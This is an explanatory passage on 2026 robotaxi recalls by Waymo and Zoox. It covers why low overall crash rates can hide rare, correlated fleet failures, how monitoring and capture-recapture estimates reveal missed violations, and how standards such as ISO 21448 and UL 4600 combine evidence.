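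At least one later incident, the January case, involved a human mistake. The fix may have corrected the fault described in the filing but left other ways for a car to pass a bus. If so, its validation could have been sound for that fault without supporting the broader claim that the cars now obeyed the law around school buses.

Waymo replied to the new query that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and decides to pursue it.

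### Closed lanes, floods and smoke

Other recalls in 2026 also concerned rare situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes how its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones. One car entered a zone on 11 April and five more did on 19 April, when they passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

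Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

That fix was not enough either. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were forming a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a second recall,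 covering 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the closed-lane events had involved no collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

Waymo filed another recall at the same time, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November. Rules for labelling one frame at a time work badly in such a case, because the correct action depends on an instruction that is no longer visible.

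Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its entire fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Quartz (2026) describes the event that prompted the recall, in Las Vegas on 20 June. An empty car reached thick smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet set out cones. It braked sharply as it tried to get clear, then stopped, and a remote employee backed it out. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind.

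Waymo had also issued a recall over flooded roads in May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane on a faster road. The stated causes in these four filings involve different parts of the driving system.

| Situation | Company and date of recall | Fault stated in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Waymo, December 2025 | Car wrongly determines that it is obstructing a priority vehicle |
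| Flooded lanes | Waymo, May 2026 | Car detects the hazard and slows, but may not stop |
| Freeway construction zones | Waymo, June 2026 | Car gives other hazards too much priority, fails to recognise the zone, or both |
| Heavy smoke | Zoox, July 2026 | Software may not detect the smoke and respond to it |

Only the last two filings mention a failure to detect or recognise something. Even in those, it is hard to separate failures of detection from failures of response, because Waymo gives two possible causes for the construction-zone events and does not say how many events each explains. A larger set of labelled road images might have helped with smoke and construction zones, but it would have done little about the buses or the floods.

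The recalls also differ greatly in how much evidence lay behind them. Zoox acted after one event, which was a reasonable precaution but supports only a very rough estimate of how often smoke would cause trouble. Waymo had repeated events and still needed several attempts at the construction-zone problem. The regulator was concerned about more than these individual faults. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that, a week before the Zoox recall, the top US vehicle-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

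### Few crashes and repeated failures

Waymo's crash record looks very good despite these recalls. In a 2025 peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By September 2026, according to Rivers, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

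Waymo made the comparisons itself, and they depend on its choice of human benchmark. Human drivers report many crashes incompletely, and Waymo's cars don't drive everywhere that people do. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to come from those factors alone. The crash record need not conflict with the recalls, because the two measure different things.

If a fleet drives in several kinds of situation, its overall crash rate is

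overall rate = the sum, over all situations, of (share of miles in that situation) × (crash rate in that situation).

Suppose that one situation accounts for one mile in 100,000. In it, the automated car crashes 100 times as often as a human driver, while everywhere else it crashes a tenth as often. If human drivers have the same crash rate in every situation, the car's overall rate, as a share of theirs, is

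0.99999 × 0.1 + 0.00001 × 100 = 0.101.

The fleet would have 89.9% fewer crashes than human drivers, and removing the dangerous situation would raise that figure to about 90%. Even a severe problem of this kind would barely change the overall crash rate, so nobody could find it by watching that rate.

The school-bus events had no effect on the crash rate, because nobody was hit. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025. The 12 citations amount to about 0.7 per million miles. That rate doesn't show how reliably the cars stopped for school buses, because most of those miles involved no school bus.

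The more useful denominator is the number of stopped buses that the cars encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. Twenty-five illegal passes would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars encountered 2,500 stopped buses, but 0.01% if they encountered 250,000. These rates would justify very different responses, and a list of violations alone doesn't show which is correct.

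Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas if one human driver misreads a closed ramp, the next may well notice the signs. Of the 13 construction-zone events listed in the June recall, 12 happened on two days. Seven cars entering lanes in the Bay Area on one day, or a thousand cars driving safely past an ordinary exit, should not be counted as independent trials. Margins of error that assume independent miles, including the 3/n rule, will therefore be too narrow for a fleet.

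Shared software also has an advantage, because a correction can reach every car within days. Waymo updated more than 3,000 vehicles in less than two weeks, far less time than it would take to teach 3,000 human drivers the same lesson. But an update can introduce a fault just as quickly. The August 2025 release did so, and the millions of safe miles driven with earlier versions were little help in predicting it.

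None of these events involved an attacker. But if every car in a fleet makes the same mistake in the same scene, an attacker who can recreate the scene can reproduce the mistake. A low crash rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the cars are safe from this, just as it was weak evidence that they would handle closed ramps correctly.

### What monitoring sees and misses

A company or regulator can study only the failures that leave a record, and crashes leave the clearest one. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. Waymo reported minor injuries.

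A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may leave no crash report. The first federal school-bus investigation began with a news story, although Waymo's monitoring had found an event from the same day. NHTSA later made a separate request for video of incidents that the crash-reporting order did not cover. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each one, which would show whether the company was finding the violations through its own monitoring or mostly depending on outsiders.

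The number of recorded violations depends heavily on outside observers. According to NTSB, the bus in the January 2026 incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal. Austin's higher count doesn't show that Waymo's cars behaved worse there, because they may have met more buses or the district may have looked harder for violations. A city without bus cameras could have had as many violations and recorded none.

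Internal monitoring can miss some faults. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault while investigating an increase in events. Comparing recent events with earlier ones is a good way to detect a fault introduced by an update, but a fault present from the beginning produces no increase. Automatic searches of driving logs can also miss whatever the car's software failed to recognise, such as a closed-lane sign.

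Antivirus companies face a worse version of the same problem. Users often complain when a detector blocks a harmless program, so companies tend to learn of false alarms. But a detector raises no alarm when it misses a malicious file, and the malware may be designed to stay hidden. The company learns of the error only if another security layer catches the program, a researcher finds it or a victim notices the damage. A fall in reported misses could mean that the detector has improved or that attackers have become harder to notice.

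Comparing two sources of reports can give some idea of how many failures both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, came from counting wild animals. If one source finds a failures, another finds b, and m appear on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b / m.

Suppose a company's monitoring finds 20 illegal passes, bus cameras find 15, and 10 appear in both records. The estimated total is 30. The two records contain 25 different events, so about five remain undetected. The estimate assumes that the sources find events independently. If both tend to detect the most obvious failures, their records will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method could be badly misleading for malware designed to avoid every product.

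Near misses can also provide early warning, because they are more common than crashes. A company might count how often its cars brake hard or come close to a pedestrian. But these counts are useful only if the events are related to the harm that matters. Waymo's cars, for example, could have passed many school buses at low speed without braking hard or nearly hitting anyone, until a child stepped out.

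### How safety standards combine the evidence

Safety standards for automated driving don't rely on any single test. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design or its performance is inadequate for the situation. Older vehicle-safety standards concentrated on faults such as a broken sensor or a failed circuit.

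The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design and testing the result. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied road driving and simulation, and keep monitoring the system after release. The aim is to make both groups small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Zoox's smoke event fits this scheme well because a situation the company had apparently not handled became one it could test.

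The school-bus fault is harder to classify as known or unknown. Waymo knew that stopped school buses were important, and the yielding feature had not caused this behaviour before, but a software update made a familiar scenario hazardous. Developers therefore have to check the boundary between known and unknown again after a change, including for situations that the system used to handle correctly.

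UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The standard does not set a required number of miles or a minimum detection rate. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument should address, and requires an independent assessment. A developer might use track tests to support one claim, simulation for another and an engineering analysis for a third, but must explain why the evidence is relevant to the roads where the car will drive.

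Events that cause no harm can be useful evidence in a safety case. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the car remains stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its signals. A single illegal pass is evidence against that claim, even if the crash rate is very low. Under UL 4600, developers define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when part of the argument may no longer hold. The choice of indicators matters because a developer that monitors only collisions will not learn that the school bus claim is false until after a collision.

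A company may write a persuasive document without finding the important weaknesses. An assessor can check whether the evidence supports the stated claims more easily than spot a missing one. The standard's lists of hazards help, but they have the same limitation as a driving dataset's list of object categories. Even so, critics can challenge specific points in a written argument, which they can't do with an average accuracy or crash rate.

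UN regulators also combine several kinds of evidence. Their method for assessing automated driving uses a catalogue of traffic scenarios, simulation, and tests on tracks and public roads. Regulators also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must monitor and report on its vehicles after they enter service. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires both physical tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes. Countries that apply such rules can require this evidence before approving a vehicle.

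The US has no equivalent federal approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. States can add their own controls, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways. This arrangement lets companies improve their systems through experience, but it relies heavily on prompt reporting and effective fixes.

Approval before release might not have prevented the school-bus fault, since it appeared in an update to a system already carrying passengers. An auditor could have checked whether Waymo retested its yielding rules after changing the prediction software. In-service reporting could have revealed the violations sooner, but only if Waymo had been required to report traffic violations as well as crashes.
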